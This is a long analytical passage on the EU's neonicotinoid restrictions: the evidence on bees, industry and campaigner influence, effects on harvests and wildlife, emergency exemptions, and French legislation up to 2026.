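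The note suggests that some of the reviewers wanted a ban before the review began. This matters because reviewers decide which studies to include and how to describe them. The task force calls itself independent, and its papers state that the donors, who included beekeepers' associations, had no role in designing or writing them. That statement addresses the donors' influence but not the influence of the reviewers' own convictions.

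The charge casts much less doubt on the experiments. No public document connects the plan to the papers by Henry's and Whitehorn's teams that prompted the EU review. Even if one did, critics would still have to explain why later field trials, including the largest, which Bayer and Syngenta helped fund, also found signs of harm to bumblebees.

David Zaruk, a Brussels blogger who once worked for the chemical industry, made a similar charge about the bee guidance, arguing that campaigners had shaped it through sympathetic members of EFSA's working group. EFSA requires its experts to declare their interests, and it opened the draft to public comment in September 2012, so manufacturers could object too. Beekeepers had complained of industry influence on the older test scheme, which drew on advice from an expert group that included company scientists.

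The 2023 revision is a rough test of Zaruk's claim. The member states chose the new honeybee limit themselves, and it was only slightly looser than EFSA's, so a strict limit is possible without a biased working group. The revision gives EFSA less support on wild bees, because the states set no numerical limit for them.

### The unpublished company trials

In 2016, Greenpeace obtained two studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through a freedom-of-information request. Bayer had commissioned one on clothianidin, and Syngenta had commissioned the other on thiamethoxam. Researchers fed honeybee colonies sugar solution containing different concentrations of the insecticides and let the bees forage outdoors. Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative news site, reported serious harm to colonies at high concentrations and weaker effects at around 40 to 50 parts per billion. Confidentiality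 rules barred it from publishing the studies in full.

The companies replied, reasonably, that the trials had to include harmful doses because they were meant to find the highest dose without an effect. The EPA had asked for the trials and agreed the method, so the companies had not hidden the results from the American regulator. Bayer put the no-effect level at 20 parts per billion and Syngenta put it at 50. Syngenta also argued that residues from treated seed are below 10 parts per billion.

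Typical residues support that argument for honeybees, but the margin can be small. EFSA's worst-case estimate for clothianidin in rape nectar was 16 parts per billion, just below Bayer's no-effect level. The trials also provide little evidence about wild bees, since Whitehorn's experiment suggests that much lower concentrations can harm bumblebees.

Syngenta's public statements were harder to defend. A month earlier, it had told Unearthed that no study it had commissioned for regulators had shown that thiamethoxam damages colony health. It now acknowledged effects in one such study but called them transient. Outside scientists needed the data to judge whether they were. Christian Krupke, an entomologist at Purdue University, pointed out that publishing the data would also save them from repeating expensive work.

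Campaigners overstated the discovery in turn. SumOfUs claimed on its petition page, *Bayer and Syngenta stop suppressing bee research*, that the companies "knew it all along". The companies did know that high doses harm colonies, as did everyone else in the field.

### Why the restrictions passed and the guidance stalled

Eight of the 27 governments changed their position between the two votes in 2013, during the weeks of heaviest lobbying. Six moved towards the restrictions. Bulgaria, Estonia and Germany went from abstention to support, and Greece, Ireland and Lithuania from opposition to abstention. Two moved away, Britain from abstention to opposition and Italy from support to opposition. This is only weak evidence that the campaigners were more persuasive, because governments also had EFSA's findings and their own farmers to consider.

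The changes made no legal difference, because both votes ended in deadlock. The manufacturers needed a qualified majority against the restrictions to stop them, and they were never close to getting one.

They may have had more success with the 2013 bee guidance, where the outcome suited them better. In 2019, with the member states still unwilling to endorse the whole document, the Commission proposed to adopt only part of it, mainly the test for acute effects on honeybees. The European Parliament objected by 533 votes to 67 because it considered this too weak.

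The manufacturers lobbied for delay, but several governments had their own objections. The public could not tell which governments were responsible, because the Commission refused to release the documents showing their positions. The French campaign group Pollinis sued for access. The General Court ruled in its favour in September 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in January 2025.

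The voting procedure explains at least part of the difference. The Commission could impose the restrictions when governments deadlocked over them, but it waited for governments' support on the guidance, so deadlock left the old test scheme in place. Opponents of the guidance only had to persuade enough governments to withhold support, which is much easier than assembling a majority.

### Regulation 2019/1381

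British MPs had complained in 2013 that the system for approving pesticides was opaque. The committee's chair, Joan Walley, accused companies of criticising other people's studies while keeping their own confidential, according to the Center for Food Safety's *Report challenges industry research practices, raising questions at home and abroad*. The EU changed its rules only after a similar dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, when more than a million people signed a petition that also called for reform of pesticide approvals. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 has applied since 27 March 2021. It covers pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses, and works as follows:

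1. A company that commissions a study to support an EU application must notify EFSA of its title, scope, laboratory and planned dates before it begins. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA too.
2. If the company wants to renew an approval, it must also submit its plans for new studies, and EFSA invites the public to comment on them.
3. When the company applies, EFSA compares the application with the register. If a study is missing from either without a good reason, the application is invalid, and the company faces a delay of about six months after it corrects the omission.
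4. EFSA publishes the studies, except for details such as manufacturing processes that the company can show are confidential.
5. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies.

The register makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable trial. Suppose an insecticide reduces colonies by 10% and each trial has an 18% chance of detecting this, as in the earlier example with five fields per arm. If a company runs five trials, the chance that at least one shows significant harm is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. Without the register, the company could submit only the other trials, but EFSA can now ask for the missing study.

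Publication helps differently, by letting outsiders check the analysis. The St Andrews statisticians showed how little Syngenta's French trial could prove, but they could do so only because the company chose to give them its data. Under the new rules, they could have started from the published study.

Companies still pay for most safety studies and choose the laboratory. Neither measure makes trials larger, so a trial with two fields remains uninformative after EFSA registers and publishes it. Public comments on planned studies could identify such a design before the trial starts, but only when a company seeks a renewal.

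The regulation also has gaps. EFSA makes a notification public only after the company applies, so a company that abandons a product after a bad result may never have to reveal the study. The duty to notify covers studies meant to support an EU application, but the trials Greenpeace obtained were for an American regulator. A separate EU rule requires companies to report new information about harmful effects of authorised products, but relies on them to recognise and disclose it.

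Academic scientists and campaign groups do not have to register their studies, although they too may prefer to publish striking results. The regulation also does not cover private meetings with ministers, letters to EFSA's director, or economic forecasts such as the Humboldt study.

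## Studies of harvests, substitute insecticides and wildlife after the restrictions

English farmers sowed their first winter oilseed rape without neonicotinoid seed treatment in late summer 2014. In several eastern counties, cabbage stem flea beetles badly damaged the crop within weeks. The adults eat the seedlings, and the larvae feed inside the plant over winter. Researchers could compare actual losses with the 2013 forecast of up to €17 billion over five years, but prices, weather and the beetle's resistance to other insecticides also affected those losses.

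### English oilseed rape

Charles Scott and Paul Bilsborrow of Newcastle University surveyed 204 farms in each of the first two seasons. The university and Rural Business Research, a farm survey consortium, paid for the second survey. In *A further investigation into the impact of the ban on neonicotinoid seed* (2017), they estimated that the beetle destroyed 3% of England's rape area in the first season and 5% in the second. But farmers resowed most of the damaged land in the second season, so they completely lost only about 5,800 hectares, or 1.1% of the crop, compared with 6,600 hectares the year before.

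The cost was £22 million in the first season and £18.4 million in the second, of which £12.8 million was for insecticides and spraying. The total comes to about £35 per hectare, or 7% of the £503 margin that the survey assumed for a hectare of rape.

The £18.4 million is the cost of the beetle, which is not quite the same as the cost of the restrictions. It includes sprays that farmers would have used anyway. When the government allowed treated seed on about 5% of the national crop in 2015, six of the eight surveyed farms that sowed it still sprayed against the beetle. The figure also leaves out what farmers saved by not buying the seed coating. An omission that makes it too low is the reduced yield from damaged plants that survived.

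Even so, the cost was far below the £630 million a year that the NFU had warned of, although that forecast covered all of Britain and several crops.

The larger effect may have been that farmers stopped growing rape. According to the NFU's *Another week, another study on pesticides and bees*, the area in England and Wales fell by nearly 50% after the ban. But the UK area was already falling, from a peak of 756,000 hectares in 2012 to 675,000 in 2014, the last harvest from treated seed. It reached 579,000 in 2016, so nearly half of the fall since 2012 came before the restrictions could have affected the crop.

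Farmers also had other reasons to grow less rape. Those who reduced their area in the second season cited crop rotation 57 times, price 26 times and the beetle 17 times. The levy-funded farming body AHDB found in *Assessing the impact of the restrictions on the use of neonicotinoid seed* that about 11% of growers would have planted more rape for the 2015 harvest if they could have used treated seed. The restrictions clearly discouraged some growers, but not all of the decline can be attributed to them.

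### The manufacturers' estimate for the EU

*Banning neonicotinoids in the European Union* (Noleppa, 2017), which Bayer and Syngenta funded, gave a much larger estimate. It combined 13 groups of studies and put the average loss of oilseed rape yield at 4%, or 912,000 tonnes a year. It estimated that farmers lost about €400 million a year in sales and spent nearly €120 million more on spraying. With losses further along the supply chain, the total was almost €880 million a year.

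The estimates behind the 4% average differ widely. Those for the UK alone ranged from 1% to 9%, and the one for Romania was 22%. Both EU-wide estimates came from the European Seed Association, a lobby group that supported the study.

Noleppa concluded that the losses were much larger than expected. But the new estimate of €880 million is only about a quarter of the €3.4 billion a year forecast in 2013. The forecast covered six crops and the new estimate only one, so comparing them doesn't show whether losses were larger or smaller than expected. The estimate that the ban led farmers elsewhere to convert 533,000 hectares to cropland is even weaker, because it assumes they replaced every missing tonne by farming new land.

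Some of the forecasts later reappeared as if they were findings. *Evaluating the Role of Seed Treatments in Canola/Oilseed Rape Production* lists 50,000 jobs at risk among the effects of the restrictions, the same number as in the 2013 forecast.

### Steady yields in Sweden

Swedish harvests showed no such loss. Lundin (2021), in *Consequences of the neonicotinoid seed treatment ban on oilseed rape production*, compared national statistics from before and after the restrictions. Average winter rape yields rose from 3,090 to 3,290 kilograms per hectare, while spring rape yields barely changed, going from 1,860 to 1,850.

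But these averages include only the fields that farmers still sowed. The area of spring rape fell by about 90%, to around 4,000 hectares. If the farmers with the worst pest problems stopped growing it first, the average could stay the same even if each remaining field did worse. Most of the drop came in 2014, before anyone had tried growing the crop without treated seed, so farmers were acting on what they expected. Later monitoring in unsprayed plots found no increase in flea beetle damage to spring rape.

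Meanwhile, the area of winter rape grew by about 40%, helped by milder winters and hardier varieties. Cabbage stem flea beetles became more numerous, but mild winters help them too, so it is hard to tell how much of their increase the ban caused. Sweden also had the advantage that pyrethroids, the main insecticides farmers sprayed instead, still worked against the beetle there.

### French sugar beet in 2020

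An average over several years can also hide one disastrous season. French beet growers could use treated seed until 2018. Their first season without it, 2019, brought no major outbreak of disease. But after the mild winter of 2019–20, aphids reached the fields early and spread virus yellows, a group of diseases that stunt the plants. The national yield in 2020 was roughly 30% below the average of the previous five years, and some growers lost much more. A summer drought contributed, so the loss of treated seed cannot explain the whole drop.

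Seed treatment works like insurance against bad years such as 2020. If a 30% loss happened once every five years, the average loss would be only 6% a year, but a farm or sugar factory might not survive the bad year. A survey of 2019 alone would have missed most of the benefit of treated seed, and a survey of 2020 alone would have exaggerated it. The government responded to the losses by temporarily allowing treated beet seed again.

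### What farmers used instead

The Commission's research centre ran the broadest survey of how farmers adapted. Kathage, Castañera and colleagues interviewed 100 farmers in each of eight regions for *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management* (2017). All had used one of the three restricted substances or fipronil. The farmers reported their insecticide use for two seasons before the restrictions and one season after.

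The table shows how many times farmers applied insecticide to the soil or leaves per hectare. A product with two active substances counts twice. The years are when farmers sowed the crop.

| Region and crop | Main type of seed in 2014 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of England, rape | Untreated | 0.74 | 0.72 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Germany, rape | Untreated | 2.32 | 2.40 | 3.11 |
| Czech Republic, rape | Untreated | 3.60 | 3.86 | 4.36 |
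| Northern Great Plain (Hungary), sunflower | Untreated | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Aquitaine (France), maize | Treated with thiacloprid | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Aragon (Spain), maize | Treated with thiacloprid | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lombardy (Italy), maize | Untreated | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Andalusia (Spain), sunflower | Treated with tefluthrin | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Where another seed treatment was available, most farmers switched to it. In Aquitaine, the share of farmers using thiacloprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU had not restricted, rose from 5% to 90%. Where there was no alternative, farmers sowed untreated seed and sprayed more, mainly with pyrethroids. Farmers in Lombardy changed little because Italy had suspended neonicotinoid seed treatments on maize in 2008, although about 15% of those surveyed were still using them.

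The nearly fivefold increase in the East of England leaves out the seed coating. If each treated crop counts as one more application, the figure only doubles, from about 1.7 to 3.4. The survey also covered most of the counties that the beetle hit hardest that autumn. In the Czech Republic and Aragon, insecticide use was already rising before the restrictions. Hungarian sunflower growers changed a year early because seed companies, expecting a ban, had cut production of treated seed.

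Kathage and colleagues also asked farmers about yields, which changed slightly in some regions. The team drew no conclusion about the restrictions because many other things affect a harvest. Spending on insecticide applications rose from €19 to €29 per hectare in Aquitaine, but in most regions too few farmers answered the question about spending.

English farmers sprayed their oilseed rape against the flea beetle an average of twice in 2014/15, the first season after the restrictions, and 1.4 times in 2015/16, even though they reported more damage in the second season. Scott and Bilsborrow suggest that farmers were becoming aware that pyrethroids no longer worked well.

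Scientists first identified this resistance in German beetles in 2008, so the restrictions did not create it. But more spraying probably helped it spread, because resistant beetles survive a spray and breed. By 2021, the beetle was resistant to the only synthetic insecticide still licensed against it in the UK, according to *Quantifying the impacts of the neonicotinoid restriction on oilseed rape pest control* (Coston, 2021). The ban and the resistance made each other's effects worse. Effective sprays could have replaced much of the protection from treated seed, and treated seed would have limited the harm from the resistance.

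### Whether the substitutes were safer for bees

Pyrethroids can also harm bees. One of them, lambda-cyhalothrin, increased worker losses in Gill's bumblebee experiment, but those bees had to walk over a sprayed surface to reach their food. Farmers spray young oilseed rape against flea beetles months before it flowers, and the plant does not carry pyrethroids into its nectar and pollen. Lundin therefore expects bees to be less exposed to pyrethroids than they were to neonicotinoids from treated seed, but calls this speculation. Other beneficial insects may have gained less from the restrictions, because pyrethroid sprays may harm the natural enemies of pests about as much as treated seed does.

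Bees also depend on oilseed rape for food. They probably benefited from the restrictions where farmers kept growing the crop. Where farmers gave it up, this removed a source of insecticide exposure but also a large supply of nectar, and the net effect on bees is unknown.

Thiacloprid is less toxic to bees than the three restricted substances, but it is also systemic. *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides* reports that it was found in 29% of 41 pollen samples from Spanish apiaries between 2012 and 2015. Some of the substitutes were only temporary. In 2020, largely because of risks to human health, the EU withdrew both thiacloprid and chlorpyrifos, which most of the Czech rape growers had sprayed.

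The number of applications cannot show whether the danger to bees rose or fell, because a spray on bare seedlings counts the same as one on open flowers. Judging the change in danger would require records of the dose, toxicity and timing of each treatment.

### Residues after 2013

Bees encountered less of the restricted substances after 2013, but exposure did not stop. *Neonicotinoid residues in UK honey despite European Union moratorium* (Woodcock, Ridding and colleagues, 2018) reports at least one of the three substances in 11 of 21 honey samples from 2014 (52%) and 25 of 109 from 2015 (23%), all from British amateur beekeepers. The 2014 sample is small. The beekeepers had also stored that honey for a year longer, so some of the insecticide may have broken down, in which case the true drop was larger.

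In 2015, honey from hives surrounded by more oilseed rape contained more residue, although farmers had grown that year's rape from untreated seed. The likely source was the soil. A crop absorbs only 2% to 20% of the insecticide on its seed, and much of the rest can stay in the ground:

fraction left = (1/2)^(days ÷ half-life)

Published half-lives run from 200 to more than 1,000 days. After a year, 28% of the insecticide would remain if its half-life were 200 days, and 78% if it were 1,000. Farmers also kept adding more by sowing treated winter cereals, which was allowed until 2018. Governments granted 206 emergency authorisations for the three substances between 2013 and 2019, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *EU action on halting decline of pollinators is fruitless*.

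French researchers found residues, mainly imidacloprid, in oilseed rape nectar from 48% of the fields they studied over five years. Using a risk model, they calculated that in two of those years at least 12% of the fields were contaminated enough to kill half the bees foraging there, according to a 2019 press release from the research institute INRAE. They did not observe these deaths, so the residue measurements are the stronger evidence. The measurements show that a ban on treating one crop does not quickly rid its nectar of residues.

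Results from sugar beet were more reassuring for honeybees. *Potential Risk of Residues From Neonicotinoid‐Treated Sugar Beet Flowering Weeds* describes a survey of four treated and three untreated plots in Germany. In the treated plots, researchers found residues in 88% of weed and beet shoot samples but none in nectar or dead bees. A risk model indicated no danger to honeybees. The model does not cover solitary bees, and the researchers also found residues in the nests of one solitary species.

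### A small rise in French birds

The main study of birds after the ban comes from Thomas Perrot of the Foundation for Research on Biodiversity in Paris and his colleagues. In 2025, they compared counts of 57 species at more than 1,900 French sites for 2013–2018 and 2019–2022. Sites where farmers used neonicotinoids had 12% fewer insect-eating birds than sites where they did not. By 2022, insect-eating birds had increased by 2% to 3%, according to Briefly's *With neonicotinoid pesticide ban, France's birds make a tentative recovery*.

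Good News Network's *Birds start to show signs of recovery after bee harming pesticide ban* mistakenly reports the 12% gap as an increase. It also quotes the paper's title, which calls the recovery "weak". Even if the ban caused the whole rise, it would close at most about a quarter of the gap.

Four years of counts is also a short record for detecting such a small change, since a mild winter or a good breeding season can move bird numbers by more than 3%. The "before" period is an imperfect baseline too, because the 2013 restrictions already applied for most of it. The 2018 restrictions mainly ended the use of treated seed for winter cereals and beet.

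Other pesticides are harder to rule out. Researchers at France's natural history museum compared sales of 242 pesticide substances with counts of 64 bird species, and 25 species were significantly less common where sales were higher, according to PAN Europe's *The more pesticides, the fewer birds*. Farms that used neonicotinoids probably used many of these substances too, so the 12% gap may partly reflect other pesticides or intensive farming. The rise after the ban is better evidence of an effect from neonicotinoids, because most other features of a site change slowly, but the rise was small.

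The long-term trend is still downward. *«C’est frappant d'entendre si peu d’alouettes»* (Grepinet, 2026) reports that birds in French towns and countryside have declined by nearly 30% in thirty years. At that rate, a rise of 2% to 3% makes up for about two years of decline. *French minister quits as farm bill opens door to contested pesticides* (Reuters, 2026) describes a French law of July 2026 that temporarily readmits two pesticides accused of harming bees, so the bird counts may soon allow another test.

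### Why nobody knows how far bees recovered

French scientists could look for changes in bird numbers because volunteers had counted birds at fixed sites for years. Fontaine's *Birds decline in French agricultural areas* describes a network of 2,000 sites, about 900 of which volunteers visit each year. The EU had no comparable monitoring of wild bees when it restricted the three substances in 2013.

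The first European red list of bees was published only in 2014, and it left the conservation status of 1,048 of the EU's roughly 1,900 species undetermined, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Protection of wild pollinators in the EU* (2020). Red lists estimate extinction risk, so even a complete one could not show whether bees became more common near rape fields after 2013. The EU's main conservation law, the Habitats Directive, requires governments to report on the species it protects, but these include none of the 52 bee species at greatest risk.

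In 2018, the Commission launched a Pollinators Initiative with 31 actions, one of which was the outdoor ban it had already adopted. The European Court of Auditors found that the initiative had no targets and no arrangements for monitoring progress.

Butterfly numbers are better recorded than bee numbers, though they cannot replace bee counts. An index of 17 grassland butterfly species fell by 39% between 1990 and 2017, but apparently stabilised from 2013. The timing fits the restrictions, but grassland butterflies do not depend on oilseed rape or maize, and the index covers many regions where farmers used little treated seed.

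To measure the effect on bees, researchers would have had to count them at the same sites before and after the restrictions, both where farmers had used treated seed and where they had not. The effect is then the difference between two changes:

effect = change at treated sites − change at untreated sites

If a drought follows the restrictions, and bees decline by 10% at the untreated sites but only 2% at the formerly treated ones, the restrictions have reduced the decline by 8 percentage points. A simple count before and after would make the policy look like a failure, because bees declined everywhere.

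Such a programme would have needed to be large. If the change had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across sites, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula for field trials gives about 141 sites per group to detect a difference of 10 points, and nearly 1,600 per group to detect a difference of 3 points. Researchers would also have needed to measure residues and record which insecticides farmers used instead, because contaminated soil and new sprays could hide a benefit from the restrictions.

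Suitable comparison sites existed. France, the EU's largest producer of oilseed rape, had no authorised rape products containing the restricted substances just before the EU restrictions, while nearly all the growers surveyed in England and eastern Germany had used them. The Commission opened its review in spring 2012 and the ban on treated seed began in December 2013, so even bee counts that began only when the review opened could have covered one or two summers before the ban. More years would have been better, because bee numbers vary greatly with the weather.

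Extending the analysis of English wild bee records by Woodcock's team could still provide a partial answer. The records they used end in 2011, but volunteers have kept recording bees. Researchers could test whether species that feed on oilseed rape still disappeared faster than other species after farmers began sowing untreated seed.

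## Exemptions and reversals since 2013

The EU has never repealed its restrictions on the three substances, and in 2018 it made them stricter. Farmers in many countries still sowed treated seed for years afterwards, because their governments granted emergency authorisations. France banned every neonicotinoid, including those the EU still approved, and its Parliament has since voted three times to allow exceptions.

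### Permits for 120 days

Governments granted 206 emergency authorisations between 2013 and 2019, covering crops such as sugar beet, oilseed rape, maize and sunflower. PAN Europe later counted 236 permits for 14 banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. These counts measure how often governments used the procedure but not how much insecticide farmers applied, because one permit can cover a few fields or a country's whole beet crop.

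A permit lasts at most 120 days. This limits spraying, but farmers need only a few weeks to sow a crop, and the seed coating keeps working after the permit expires. If the insecticide has a half-life of 200 days in soil, 66% of the amount present at sowing remains after 120 days, and if the half-life is 1,000 days, 92% remains. Governments could also grant the same permit again the next year, so an emergency measure could become routine.

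In 2021 the Commission asked EFSA to check 17 permits that 11 member states had granted for neonicotinoids on sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. EFSA concluded that all 17 were justified, either because growers had no adequate alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives they had. EFSA assessed whether growers needed the insecticides, as the Commission had asked, and did not reassess the risk to bees. Its conclusion was therefore consistent with its 2018 finding that every outdoor use of the three substances posed a high risk to some bees. The resistance criterion favours applicants, since it could justify a permit for almost any crop with only one or two effective insecticides left.

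### The Court of Justice closes the route for treated seed

PAN Europe, another environmental group and a beekeeper had meanwhile challenged six permits that Belgium granted in autumn 2018 for sugar beet and several vegetables. The Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 53, the emergency clause, let a state permit something that an EU regulation expressly prohibited. On 19 January 2023, in case C-162/21, the Court of Justice ruled that it did not. A state may use Article 53 to depart from the normal rule that a product needs authorisation, but not to set aside an express EU ban on selling and sowing treated seed. The court also noted that the regulation containing Article 53 puts health and the environment ahead of improving crop production.

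The Commission banned the treated seed itself in 2013 to keep out imports, and under the ruling ten years later, that ban also prevents governments from granting emergency permits for the seed. Governments can still grant emergency permits for products that merely lack authorisation. The Conseil d'État's *Proposition de loi visant à atténuer une surtransposition* (2026), an opinion from France's highest administrative court, reads the ruling more broadly, as excluding emergency permits for any product that contains an expressly banned substance, whether on seed or in a spray.

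### Britain after Brexit

Britain kept the outdoor ban and the emergency clause in its own law when it left the EU, but the 2023 ruling did not bind it. Each year from 2021 to 2024, the government allowed growers in England to sow thiamethoxam-treated beet seed only if a forecast made on 1 March predicted that virus yellows would infect more than a set share of the crop.

| Season | Threshold | Forecast | Result |
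|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9% | 8% | Permit not used |
| 2022 | 19% | 69% | Treated seed sown |
| 2023 | 63% | 68% | Treated seed sown |
| 2024 | 65% | 83% | Treated seed sown |
| 2025 | – | – | Government refuses the permit |

The threshold was sensible because it prevented the insecticide from being used in 2021, when the forecast was low. But ministers granted the permits for 2022 and 2023 even though the government's expert committee on pesticides did not support them.

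Growers who used the treated seed could not sow a flowering crop in the same field for at least 32 months. Whether that wait was long enough depends on the insecticide's half-life. After 32 months, about 3% would remain if the half-life were 200 days, and about 51% if it were 1,000 days.

In January 2025 a new Labour government refused the permit for that season. The ban had stayed the same throughout, so only ministers' decisions about exceptions had changed what farmers could sow.

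### France bans the whole family and then makes exceptions

A French law of August 2016 banned all neonicotinoids from 1 September 2018. The EU still approved several of them, so France relied on Article 71 of the pesticide regulation. This article lets a state take its own interim measures until the EU acts, if it has asked the Commission for emergency measures and the Commission has taken none. In 2018 the French Parliament extended the ban to substances that work in the same way. A decree of December 2020 listed acetamiprid, flupyradifurone and sulfoxaflor, because EU law already covered the others. Manufacturers challenged the decree, and the Conseil d'État rejected their case in November 2022.

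France's 2016 law allowed exemptions until 1 July 2020. After virus yellows ruined much of that year's beet crop, Parliament passed a law in December allowing treated beet seed until 1 July 2023. The Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, upheld it. Ministers then issued orders on 5 February 2021 and 31 January 2022 permitting beet seed treated with imidacloprid or thiamethoxam.

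These orders satisfied the French constitution but not EU law. Four days after the Court of Justice ruled in the Belgian case, the government dropped its plan for a third season. The Conseil d’État annulled both orders on 3 May 2023, after farmers had harvested both crops.

### Why the Constitutional Council rejected the 2025 exemption

The next attempt concerned substances that the EU had not banned, so the ruling of January 2023 did not prevent it. Senator Laurent Duplomb's bill would originally have repealed the 2016 ban, according to the Assemblée nationale. Parliament amended it to let the government grant exemptions by decree for acetamiprid, flupyradifurone and sulfoxaflor. About two million people signed a petition against the law.

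France's Constitutional Council struck out the exemption on 7 August 2025. *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2025-891 DC del 7 agosto 2025* (2025), a summary by the Italian Constitutional Court's research service, sets out the reasoning. France's Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional force, guarantees a right to live in a balanced and healthy environment. Parliament may limit that right in the public interest if the limits are proportionate, and the Council accepted that protecting crops and preventing unfair competition were legitimate aims. But it objected that the exemption was open to every farm sector, including those under no particular threat, had no time limit, and covered every method of application, including spraying, which can spread the insecticide beyond the field.

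Duplomb and four other senators tried again on 30 January 2026 with a narrower bill. It covered sugar beet, cherries, apples and hazelnuts, and most of its exemptions would have lasted three years, with no renewal. The government then took up the idea in its emergency farm law. The Assembly passed the final version by 296 votes to 224 (Meshaka, 2026, *Veille juridique d’Inf’OGM du 14 juillet au 27 juillet 2026*), and the Senate passed it on 21 July.

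### Which limits made the difference

The law's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), allows acetamiprid only on hazelnuts, while the senators' bill would have allowed it on all four crops.

| | 2020 law | 2025 text | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Sugar beet | Any | Sugar beet, cherries, apples, hazelnuts |
| Substances | Neonicotinoids on treated seed | Acetamiprid, flupyradifurone, sulfoxaflor | Acetamiprid for hazelnuts, flupyradifurone for the others |
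| Time | Until 1 July 2023 | No fixed end | One year, renewable twice; the provisions expire after three years |
| Application | Treated seed | Any | Treated beet seed; other crops with measures against spray drift |
| Area | No limit in the text | No limit in the text | No limit in the text |
| Who decides | Ministers | Government, by decree | The health agency Anses, at the minister's request |
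| Constitutional Council | Upheld | Rejected | Upheld with two reservations |

Under the 2026 law, Anses has two months to decide whether an application meets every condition. There must be a serious threat to the crop, no adequate alternative and a research plan to find one. Based on the latest science, the exemption must also be unlikely to cause significant risks to human health or serious and irreversible damage to the environment. The exemption ends if any condition is no longer met. Even with an exemption, farmers need an authorised product or an emergency permit to use the substance.

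In decision 2026-914 DC of 14 August, the Constitutional Council acknowledged that the two substances affect pollinators, birds, water and soil and pose risks to human health, but it accepted the exemptions as serving the public interest. It attached two reservations, which are conditions on how the authorities must apply a law. LCP reports that they concern the geographical area of an exemption and the deadline for Anses.

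The two texts that survived both name the crops and set an end date, and the one that failed did neither. The Council gave these omissions as its reasons in 2025, so they probably mattered most. Allowing spraying cannot have been decisive on its own, since the 2026 law allows it on fruit and nut trees. The law's wording did not need to limit area either, because the Council dealt with area through a reservation. The effect of the other changes is less clear. Giving the decision to Anses and adding a test for health and the environment may have helped the 2026 law, but the 2020 law passed without that arrangement.

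An end date on each exemption does not limit how often Parliament can pass another. The first power to grant exemptions ran until July 2020, the second from December 2020 to July 2023, and the third runs from August 2026 to August 2029. By the end of the third period, the legislation will have allowed exemptions for about two thirds of the time since the ban began. The Conseil d'État saw the senators' bill as a continuation of the earlier exemptions, based on the same reasoning that farmers need temporary relief until alternatives appear.

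### Competition, grace periods and the attempt at repeal

The government argued mainly that the ban was unfair to French growers. *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (Ministère de l'Agriculture, 2026) says that only France bans the two substances, while shops can still sell imported produce treated with them. The Conseil d'État is more careful, noting that most member states authorise them for certain crops, sometimes with restrictions. Growers still have a reasonable complaint, because a national ban moves some production abroad without stopping consumers from buying treated fruit. But the same argument would apply to any rule stricter than a neighbour's, so it does little to show whether this rule protects bees.

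Two less prominent articles of the law may have effects well beyond these four crops. One now requires Anses, when it withdraws a product's authorisation, to give sellers and farmers the longest grace period that EU law allows, if the conditions for a grace period are met. That is normally six months to sell stocks and another year to use them. The other requires Anses to base its decision on another member state's conclusions when that state has led the assessment of a product. Anses can then refuse the product only if particular French farming or environmental conditions make the risk unacceptable.

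Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), an environmental law group, argued in its submission to the Constitutional Council that these articles stop Anses from responding to a serious but uncertain risk. The argument is strongest for grace periods, because Anses could previously shorten one if the evidence was worrying and now has little room to do so. It is weaker for assessments, where Anses can still impose conditions on how farmers use the product. The ministry listed both changes among the measures in force after the Council's ruling.

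The left-wing party La France insoumise proposed a bill to restore the full ban. The Assembly's economic affairs committee rejected it on 21 October 2026, according to LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*, and the party put it on the agenda for the full Assembly on 29 October. To repeal the exemptions, the bill would also have had to pass the Senate, whose majority had long supported exemptions, as David (2026) notes in *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d’urgence agricole*. The exemption procedure for beet continued, with an Anses decision due in mid-January 2027, before farmers sow the crop in spring.

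### Approvals and residue limits in Brussels

The Commission proposed a broader change in its food and feed omnibus of December 2025, which the EU is discussing. Most active substances would keep their approval without an end date. Companies currently have to apply for renewal at least every 15 years and show that their substances meet current standards. Under the proposal, the Commission would choose which substances to reassess, but the most hazardous would still need regular renewal.

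This would move the initial burden of proof from the manufacturer, which bears it in a renewal, to the Commission, which bears it in a review. The Commission met that burden for the three neonicotinoids, but only after independent scientists had published striking new experiments. A substance that few scientists study could stay on the market under old tests for much longer. The argument for the change is that assessors could spend less time on routine renewals and more on substances that give more cause for concern. That would work only if the Commission opened the reviews.

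The member states agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that the position also includes near-zero limits for residues of hazardous pesticides, and that the governments must now negotiate with the Parliament. In *Why are right wing politicians afraid of checking the impacts* (2026), PAN Europe complains that the Commission produced no impact assessment, although more than 500 scientists and doctors had called for one. The group has an obvious interest in delay, but an assessment would be useful because the Commission could estimate from past cases how many harmful substances routine renewals catch.

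Regulators can also loosen or tighten a restriction by changing residue limits, which set how much pesticide food may legally contain. These limits can determine whether farmers can use an approved product at all. When the Commission lowered the limits for acetamiprid because of its possible effects on brain development, some uses disappeared because growers could no longer be sure of meeting the new limits. Raising a limit can bring such a use back without any change to the approval.

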